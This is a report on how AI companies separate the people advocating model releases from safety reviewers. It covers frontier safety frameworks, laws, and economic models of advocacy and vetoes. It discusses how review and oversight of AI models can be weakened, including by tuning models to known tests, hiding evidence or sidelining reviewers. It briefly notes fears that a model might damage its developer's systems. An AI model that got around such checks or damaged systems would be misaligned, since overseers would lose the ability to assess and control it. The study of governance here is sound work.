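# Separating Deployment Advocacy from Safety Review inside AI Organizations

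## What it means to separate a release's advocates from its reviewers

Companies that develop large AI models test each new one before release, and someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. The people who build or sell the model often have power over those who assess its risks. They may manage the assessors, fund them, or set their deadlines. A common proposal is to separate the two jobs, as banks and drug regulators have tried to do. It is an open question whether this leads to better decisions or only to reviewers whom everyone else can ignore.

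The release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic finished in early 2026, shows the work that could be divided between advocates and reviewers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, early signs during training pointed to very strong capabilities, and staff worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, they held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether a model acts as its developers intend) before opening an early version to wide use inside the company. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. Testing then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it. Under the company's process, subject experts write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the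 file goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the company's existing assessment of catastrophic risk. The conclusion was that the risk remained low. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would provide the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work.

That account identifies the testers and the official who decides the risk finding, but it is vaguer about the release itself. Anthropic notes that its frontier safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, did not require the restriction. The card uses only "we" for whoever decided to withhold the model from general use. It doesn't disclose whether anyone argued for a wider launch or, if so, who rejected the argument.

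The case for shipping is easier to see two months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research and labs, vouches for the safety tests. Separation would reduce this kind of overlap, in which a product executive speaks for the safety of the product, though nothing in the article suggests that Penn overrode a reviewer.

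In this report, a release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available, either to the public or for use inside the company. Deployment advocates are the people whose goals, pay or standing depend on a release going ahead. Safety reviewers are the people whose job is to assess the risks of a release and the safeguards against them. These terms describe incentives and tasks rather than job titles, so an engineer who builds a model's safeguards and collects a bonus when it launches is both an advocate and a reviewer.

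A company can err by releasing a model it should have held back (a false release) or by holding back a model it should have released (a false hold). False holds also harm people. If the restriction on Mythos Preview was a false hold, it harmed every security team outside the partner group. The choice is also rarely between full release and none. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November 2026 release of a single underlying model in two forms, one with strong safeguards for all users and one for organizations that apply for access.

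### The components of separation

Separation means assigning advocacy and review to different people who do not report to the same product or research manager. In the opposite arrangement, embedded review, reviewers work in the teams that build or ship the model and report to those teams' managers. Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. A reviewer can have an independent manager but hardly any access to the model, or full access but a manager who is responsible for the launch date, so it helps to consider each component of separation on its own.

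A reviewer's reporting line is the chain of managers who decide the reviewer's pay, budget and continued employment. How separate reviewers are from advocates depends on where their reporting lines meet. If both groups report to the same head of research, that person settles every dispute between them with a launch date in mind.

The person a reviewer reports to usually also controls the reviewer's budget and can dismiss them, but not always. A head of safety may report to the chief executive while a research director allots the computing time that the tests need. Outside reviewers can also depend on the company whose models they review. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its launch under an unpaid agreement (METR 2026, summary), so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. Presumably, Anthropic could still deny METR access the next time.

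A reviewer's access covers both the model and what the company knows about it. For Mythos 5.2, METR had API access (remote access to the running model) and some information from Anthropic. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, which has some value, but readers cannot check the reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes a review with little access, of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Contact with the company was little more than a clarification of the main claim at the start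 and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end.

Reviewers also need time, which is easy to overlook. The alignment review of Mythos Preview took a day. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Short review periods also change what reviewers test. Anthropic's slower biological risk studies of Mythos Preview took too long to wait for the final model, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version and relied on automated comparisons to argue that the two versions were about equally capable. That argument is probably sound, but it is one more thing a reviewer has to take on trust. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued for "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than any fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

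Reviewers also differ in whether they can veto a release, meaning stop it, or only advise on it. The group that oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes recommendations, while a launch forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases (Google, 2026). A veto can also be narrow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation, introduced for its Astra model, that could block use inside the company. Outsiders without a formal veto sometimes get much the same result. For example, OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners because the US government asked it to.

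The last component is direct access to the board of directors. Directors can replace a chief executive, but most of them work part-time and rely on executives for information. A reviewer with direct access can tell them about a finding that management would prefer to drop.

The table places four common arrangements on these components. It gives the typical position, and individual companies depart from it.

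| Component | Embedded review | Separate internal team | Board committee | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Product or research manager | A different executive | The full board | Its own leadership |
| Budget and dismissal | The same manager | Company executives | The board or shareholders | Its own funders, though the company may control access |
| Access | Continuous and informal | Broad, but dependent on what builders pass on | Mostly summaries from executives | Whatever a contract or law provides |
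| Time | All of development, under launch pressure | Often the last weeks before launch | A few meetings | Days to weeks |
| Advice or veto | Informal influence | Either | Can overrule management | Usually advice; a regulator may have a veto |
| Route to the board | Through managers | Only if the rules provide one | Direct | By agreement, or through publication |

Reviewers further to the right in the table depend less on the advocates for their livelihood and usually know less about the model. Most of the argument over separation is about whether a company can have reviewers who are independent of the advocates and still know the model well.

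### The three lines model

In corporate risk management, the standard way to separate advocates from reviewers is the three lines model. The first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third audits both. The model's origins are unclear, but it spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might adopt it.

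In that version, the first line consists of research and product managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. They might offer a risky model only through an interface the company controls, instead of distributing the model itself. The second line is mainly the risk management and legal teams, under a chief risk officer. They might advise the first line on how to red-team a safety filter, which means attacking it to find its weak points. The third line, internal audit, might look for ways researchers could get around a policy that requires them to assess a model's effects on society.

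This is only partial separation. The advocates are in the first line and remain responsible for the risks, because the people closest to a risk are thought to be best placed to manage it. The second line is still part of management. Only internal audit is outside management and reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) urges developers to set one up, but warns that it adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. The earlier article also advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. This is a drawback because those teams include some of the people most likely to know what a model can do.

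Many organizations use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of the respondents who knew the model reported that their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence was research on internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 German chief audit executives in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Past scandals at firms that used the model are only weak evidence against it, because those firms may have implemented it badly.

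Critics cited by Schuett complain that second-line staff work too close to the profit-makers and absorb their appetite for risk. Schuett also cites the opposing complaint that second-line staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

### Two hypotheses and how to test them

Separation may protect honest risk findings from commercial pressure. The concern is more about close calls, which have become common, than about faked results. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling on many of its objectively scored tests, which left noisy trend lines and internal users' impressions to judge it by. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company gathers a lot of data, then goes by "vibes" and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions come out well.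 Still, a person whose pay or standing depends on the launch is likely to settle doubtful cases in favor of launching, quite possibly without noticing.

If this is right, separated and embedded reviewers given the same evidence about the same model should reach different findings, and the separated reviewers should more often identify risks that later prove real. More alarming findings alone would not support the claim, because separated reviewers may simply be more pessimistic. Findings should also hold steady as the launch date approaches. METR drafted its summaries of the Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 evaluations, and Anthropic could then review and edit them before METR signed off. Comparing the drafts with the final versions would be a fairly direct test for pressure.

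The rival hypothesis is that separation cuts reviewers off from knowledge, invites gaming and makes them easy to ignore or remove. Gaming means meeting or avoiding the formal requirements of a review while defeating its purpose. Builders who see the review as an obstacle imposed by another team might tune a model to the known tests, or describe a new model as a minor update that needs no review. Reviewers can also game the process. If they take the blame for approving unsafe models but never for holding back safe ones, they have reason to demand evidence that no model could supply. Reviewers are marginalized when they keep their posts but lose information, staff, access or influence, and a team with no part in building the product is easy to marginalize.

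Evidence for this view would include reviewers learning only after launch of dangers the builders already knew about, or models doing well on the official tests but badly on slight variations of them. It would also include adverse findings that don't change the terms of release, and reviewers losing funding or invitations after an unwelcome report. If embedded reviewers found more of the serious defects in comparable models, and sooner, that would be strong evidence.

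An episode from autumn 2026 offers some support to each side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version conceded that the true figure might be higher. A reviewer outside the company's reporting line therefore put on record a doubt that the public report had left out. But the review appeared on November 5, months after the models in question. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 four days later, it decided that the new model did not trigger its category for automated research, the one decision on risk categories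 that Mowshowitz disputes. There is little sign that the review influenced that decision.

Each hypothesis could be true of a different component. An independent reporting line might protect findings while poor access makes them worse, so a comparison that changes everything at once will not show which component caused the result.

Scoring reviewers by the number of releases they block is a mistake because it misses the changes they make to releases that go ahead. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its evaluations could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached that level and judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It launched the model two days later, with tighter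 limits on advanced security work. The evaluations did not block the release, but they changed its safeguards, date and terms of access.

Counting blocked releases can make worse review look better. Suppose two companies each build ten models, two of them dangerous. At the first, the reviewers block two harmless models and pass both dangerous ones, making four errors. At the second, the builders know what the reviewers will look for and fix the dangerous models before submitting them, so the reviewers block nothing and make no errors. A count of blocked releases would rank the first company higher. A better measure is the rate of each kind of error: false releases, where reviewers pass a dangerous model, and false holds, where they block a harmless one. These rates are hard to obtain. A false release may show up as an incident, but a false hold leaves little evidence unless the company later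 releases the model, or a competitor releases something similar, and no harm follows.

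## What AI companies' written rules say about who decides

Outsiders can rarely count how often a company wrongly releases a model or wrongly holds one back, but they can read its rules. The leading developers have all published frontier safety frameworks, and most identify who assesses a model, who approves its release and who can reverse the decision. The rules of six large developers do not clearly give any staff reviewer both a protected position and the power to stop a launch.

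### Who decides at six companies

OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about the limits of the reviewers' power. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel judges whether the model has reached one of two danger levels, High or Critical, and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, stronger safeguards, or different terms, or ask for more tests. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI adds that leadership may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

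The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and pays for the safety work the framework calls for. It could decline to reappoint a member who gave an unwelcome recommendation.

The board is the check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The restructuring terms also let the committee halt a release, so part-time directors hold the veto rather than the people who run the tests.

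Anthropic gives its internal reviewer more authority over deployment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The officer's listed duties include approving deployment decisions. Read literally, this gives the officer a veto, because a decision needs both people. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who may dismiss the officer. If the chief executive has the power to replace the officer, the chief executive can use it to get around a veto.

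The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives complaints that colleagues have broken it. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member.

Anthropic's board usually learns of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. A Risk Report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already create. An extra check is useful here because any company in a race can make this argument and deployment advocates will find it convenient.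 OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must confirm the facts, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor, but the framework does not require approval from anyone higher up.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report, public or private, whenever the Trust requests one, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the officer have already decided by then, and for now the reviewers' main power is publicity. Anthropic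 wants outside reviews to finish before the board's own and may later require this.

Both companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has started working with evaluators who have "employee-like access". The evaluators answer to their own organizations, so this is not embedded review, despite OpenAI's use of the word. The access could give independent reviewers the knowledge they usually lack, but it doesn't by itself include the power to stop a release.

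Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI gave less detail in their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since. Google DeepMind required a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level, and allowed general release only after a corporate "governance function" found the case adequate. This gave the function a formal veto, but the framework didn't list its members, and a veto provides little separation if the executives who hold it want the launch. The same doubt applies to the company's launch forum.

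At Microsoft, staff send a recommendation for deployment to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. The recommendation must show that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. The process includes no document arguing against deployment. Meta had its research and product teams review the remaining risk, with other specialists as needed, before a leadership team approved the model or asked for more work. This put advocates of deployment among the reviewers by design. xAI assigned "risk owners" to mitigate known risks but described no approval step for releases.

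| Company and date of rules | Who reviews | Who decides | Who else must approve or can overrule | Reviewer's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse a decision | Advice only |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Subject experts, then the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer together | Board and Trust must approve cases that rely heavily on marginal risk | Apparent veto for the officer, with no rule for disagreement |
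| Google DeepMind (2025) | Corporate governance function | The same function, and a launch forum | Not specified | Approval required, but members not listed |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | General board oversight | Advice only |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other specialists | A leadership team | Not specified | Advice only |
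| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The paper gives each company a percentage score on each criterion, along with supporting quotations, the reasoning for the score and a suggested improvement. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

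The median score on risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the widest in the study, and it suggests that better governance rules are not especially hard to write, since at least one competitor had already written each of them.

Scores were very low for the roles that separation depends on. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal audit. Most frameworks also qualified major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who had the final say or a veto.

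Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment exists on paper, not how good it is or whether anyone keeps it. Their standard also limits what the study can show about separation, because it comes from earlier work by SaferAI, the nonprofit where they carried out the study, and already treats independent oversight as good practice. A low governance score is therefore decent evidence that a company lacks separation on paper, but no evidence that it makes worse release decisions.

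Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. It still listed the July version as current on December 2. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. The current policy asks for a strong argument that risk is low, and its firmest commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer may let careless ones take the lead, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. Both are fair points, but the change means that a reviewer who could once point to a missing safeguard now has to persuade the chief executive that an argument is weak.

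OpenAI planned to revise its decision rules but appears not to have done so as of early December 2026. In 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it was working on a new version in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of trial-and-error training. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, its post still linked to the 2025 framework.

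### What the law requires

Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since built on them. The European Union goes furthest toward separation. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start fining them in August 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

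Under the Code's eighth commitment, signatories divide responsibility for severe risks among people who oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance about them, much as in the three lines model. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development, which is close to separation as defined here. The people who provide assurance report to the board. Signatories must also give all four groups adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, in which managers accept challenges to their decisions, nobody retaliates against staff who raise concerns, and risk assessors have enough independence to reach unbiased findings. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with a heading for each of these duties.

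The Code still leaves the release decision to the company, and a company may not need to change much to comply. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules. The framework gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for EU purposes. The legal department manages updates to the document, and the company presents major ones to the Safety and Security Committee. For deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the 2025 framework, under which the chief executive decides and the Safety Advisory Group advises. OpenAI (2026) describes that older framework as still the foundation of its approach. It is unclear whether the Commission will consider this arrangement independent enough.

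California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not prescribe who should make those decisions. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, such as by promising only to consult reviewers rather than giving them a veto that the company could be fined for ignoring.

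SB 53 may help reviewers more by protecting their jobs. It bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on it every quarter. These rules give safety reviewers some job security and a route to the board, two parts of separation that most of the frameworks leave out. But the protection covers only reports of serious danger, so it would probably do little for a reviewer who loses influence after an ordinary disagreement over test results.

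New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and both let each company choose who makes its release decisions. The RAISE Act also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

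### Two proposals for more separation

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a launch, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer, since decision rights change less often than models do. An auditor could check, for example, whether reviewers saw the final test results before a release and whether anyone who overruled the reviewers recorded a reason.

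To balance independence and knowledge, the plan calls for a chief audit executive on the staff who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. The company could then show its most sensitive technical material to only a few auditors. Timing is a harder problem because major models have appeared about every 110 days, so an annual audit would typically come after three launches. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better but would take more time from development and safety teams.

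The plan compares designs but includes no results from a company that has tried one. The closest existing practice is probably Anthropic's commitment to hire an outside party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own policy. That review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

A second proposal covers models that a company uses internally before any public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) for splitting control of internal deployment between two bodies. A technical team would apply the safeguards and monitor how people and AI systems inside the company use the model. A separate oversight board, with broader expertise, would supervise the team and consider the larger risks. This split lets the people who know the model work closely with it while others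 judge it. The weakness is that the board would depend on what others chose to pass on, as the second line does in the three lines model.

Companies have begun to formalize review before deployment, but not necessarily to separate the reviewers from the people advocating deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is far from a separate reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

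*Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case*, published in April 2026, faulted Google DeepMind's safety case for lacking organizational safeguards. These safeguards matter because if the tests behind a safety case turn out to be wrong, someone has to notice and have the power to act. A case that omits reporting lines and decision rights gives no reason to expect either.

### What the documents leave out

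The frameworks do not show how often a decision-maker overrules a reviewer. OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, but outsiders cannot compare those records with what the company released. Even if the records showed that leadership always agreed with the group, the reason might be that leadership follows its good advice, or that the group has learned not to make recommendations leadership would reject.

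It can even be hard to tell whether a team still exists. OpenAI's May 2026 document lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. The change may well have been right, but a company that simply found its rules inconvenient would have done the same.

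The same ambiguity affects the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore also propose how to define it. Anthropic admits that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." It publishes marked-up copies of each revision, so readers can see what changed, but they can't tell whether an upcoming launch influenced the wording.

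A company can also be more cautious than its written rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company had amended its policy in April to make clear that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The amendment gave outsiders no way to predict when the company would use this option, or at whose urging.

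## Economic theory of advocates, reviewers and vetoes

A company's rules specify who reviews an AI model and who approves it, but we can't predict from those rules how these people will behave once their pay and careers depend on the result. Economists have built mathematical models of that problem since the early 1990s. These economic models set out the conditions under which separating advocacy from review should work, and outsiders can check some of those conditions. The models don't measure how often any AI company makes a bad release decision.

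The best-known argument for separation comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). A decision-maker needs evidence for and against a change and must hire people to look for it. *Advocates* argues that hiring two partisans, one for each side, can be better than hiring one impartial person to look for both kinds of evidence. This can hold even if the impartial person would be perfectly honest, because that person has too little to gain from doing the whole job.

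### Why two partisans can beat one impartial searcher

Suppose a company has given a new model to a small group of partners. It can now open the model to everyone, withdraw it, or leave access as it is. Proof of large benefits would justify opening it, and proof of serious danger would justify withdrawing it. The company keeps the limited release by default if it has both kinds of proof or neither. Searching for either kind takes effort c and succeeds with probability x = 0.3, independently of the other search.

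The company can't observe effort, so it pays according to the decision. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993), an early version of the argument, explains that this is common because it is hard to specify in a contract what good evidence would look like. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore earns more for winning the case, whatever the quality of the arguments, and voters often judge politicians by what they decided rather than how they decided it.

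In the first case, a single searcher looks for both kinds of proof and receives a reward w if the company moves away from the default in either direction. After one search, the chance of a reward is 0.3. A second search can find proof when the first found none, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but it can also find proof that cancels what the first search found, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The second search therefore adds only 0.12 to the chance of a reward, or x(1 − 2x) in general, and is worth the effort only if w is at least c/0.12, or about 8.3c. When the searcher does both searches, the company leaves the default 42% of the time, so it pays at least 3.5c on average for work that costs 2c.

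The company could instead split the job between two people. One looks only for benefits and is rewarded only if the model opens to everyone, while the other looks only for dangers and is rewarded only if the company withdraws it. Each earns the reward when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability 0.21, so a reward of c/0.21, about 4.8c, is enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, each person receives c and the company pays 2c in total, which equals the cost of the work.

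| Chance of finding each kind of proof | Reward one searcher needs | Average pay to one searcher | Reward each advocate needs | Average pay to both advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5c | 2.25c | 11.1c | 2c |
| 0.3 | 8.3c | 3.5c | 4.8c | 2c |
| 0.4 | 12.5c | 6c | 4.2c | 2c |
| 0.5 | No reward is enough | – | 4c | 2c |

At x = 0.5, a second search is as likely to destroy a case as to make one, so no reward will persuade the single searcher to do it. Above 0.5, a second search lowers the searcher's chances of having a case. A bonus for keeping the default wouldn't help, because the searcher could collect it without searching.

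The case for two advocates is therefore strongest when each search is likely to succeed, as seems true of the most capable AI models. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws was both its main benefit and its main danger. A single evaluator whose standing depended on reaching a clear verdict would have had little reason to document both.

This argument assumes that the company pays for decisions. If it could pay for each piece of proof, a single searcher would do the whole job for 3.3c per find, or 2c on average, and two advocates would have no advantage. Tirole admits that the assumption overstates the case, since colleagues often remember who argued well as well as who won. Some safety work also allows direct payment, such as a bounty for each working attack on a model's safeguards. Even then, there may be other reasons to hire partisans. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014)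 considers contracts that reward information as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

The models also leave out conscience and curiosity. A safety researcher who worries about catastrophe will look for dangers even without a bonus, but the same worry may make them look less carefully for benefits. Laboratory experiments that assign people to sides give some idea of how closely real people follow the incentives.

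### Who should search first

The equal odds in the example overstate the safety reviewer's chance of earning a reward. A new model usually improves on the last one, so proof of benefits almost always exists. Suppose the chance of finding that proof is 0.95 and the chance of finding danger stays at 0.3. A safety reviewer who gets credit only for withdrawals is then rewarded only when danger is found and proof of benefits is not, which has probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The reward would have to be about 67c to make searching worthwhile.

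The obvious remedy is to give reviewers credit for narrowing a release as well as for stopping it. Beniers, Dur and Swank work out how to do this in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003), which extends the Dewatripont–Tirole model to two periods. If both sides search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and can only pull the decision back to the default. To keep the other side working, the decision-maker has to reward the default too, and so sometimes pays people who did nothing.

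If one side goes first, the decision-maker can set the other side's reward based on what the first found. Once the deployment advocates have proved large benefits, a reviewer who receives c/x, or 3.3c, for evidence of danger that keeps the release limited has just enough reason to search. Beniers and colleagues compare this to government budgets in Europe, where spending ministries make proposals and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. However, taking turns either delays the decision or leaves each side less time. An AI company that gives its reviewers only the last days before a launch probably loses much of the benefit of having them go second.

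### Hidden evidence

Beniers and colleagues assume, as Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model does, that nobody can forge or hide evidence. But real advocates do hide evidence. As Tirole notes, we don't even expect defense lawyers to reveal facts that would hurt their clients. A product team that finds a dangerous ability while tuning a model has a similar motive to keep quiet, and the separate reviewer may never find it. At the odds in the first example, the reviewer would miss it seven times in ten.

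Combining the jobs doesn't remove the motive to hide evidence, though. A single searcher who has found both kinds of proof earns w for reporting only one and nothing for reporting both. Because nobody else is looking, the unreported proof stays hidden permanently. Palumbo argues in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems* that advocates for opposing interests watch each other, which leaves less room for manipulation, and that this works better than penalizing those who get caught.

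*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) also favors advocacy, in a setting where the experts already have the knowledge and the problem is getting them to reveal it. Under its assumptions, which include losses for anyone who tries to distort the decision, a protocol called "public advocacy" is the only one that does as well as full information.

Palumbo's reply seems right when both sides can get the evidence. It is weaker for AI companies, where reviewers have much less access than builders. A reviewer with ten days of remote access can't do much to check a team that has worked on the model for months. Separating the two roles requires rules that give reviewers the builders' test results and records, or the builders will do most of the monitoring.

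### A veto without information

A veto doesn't guarantee reviewers control over deployment decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is good. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could be worse. Similarly, if a reviewer with a veto understands only one AI model in five well enough to judge it, the builders have real authority over the other four.

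Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and then have little choice but to approve it. A safety officer with several launches to review and a week for each is in much the same position.

A veto can also reduce what reviewers learn. Suppose a subordinate has information that would make their superior's own investigation easier. If the superior can overrule them, the subordinate will share it only if the fraction of the benefit they expect when the superior chooses is larger than their own chance of finding the answer. For example, builders who expect to get 30% of what they want when a reviewer chooses, and who find the answer themselves 60% of the time, do better by withholding the information. Builders whom nobody could overrule would not have this reason to withhold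 it, so a reviewer who can only advise may well learn more. This supports the concern that separation cuts reviewers off from knowledge, although the cause here is the combination of a veto and conflicting goals rather than the separate reporting line.

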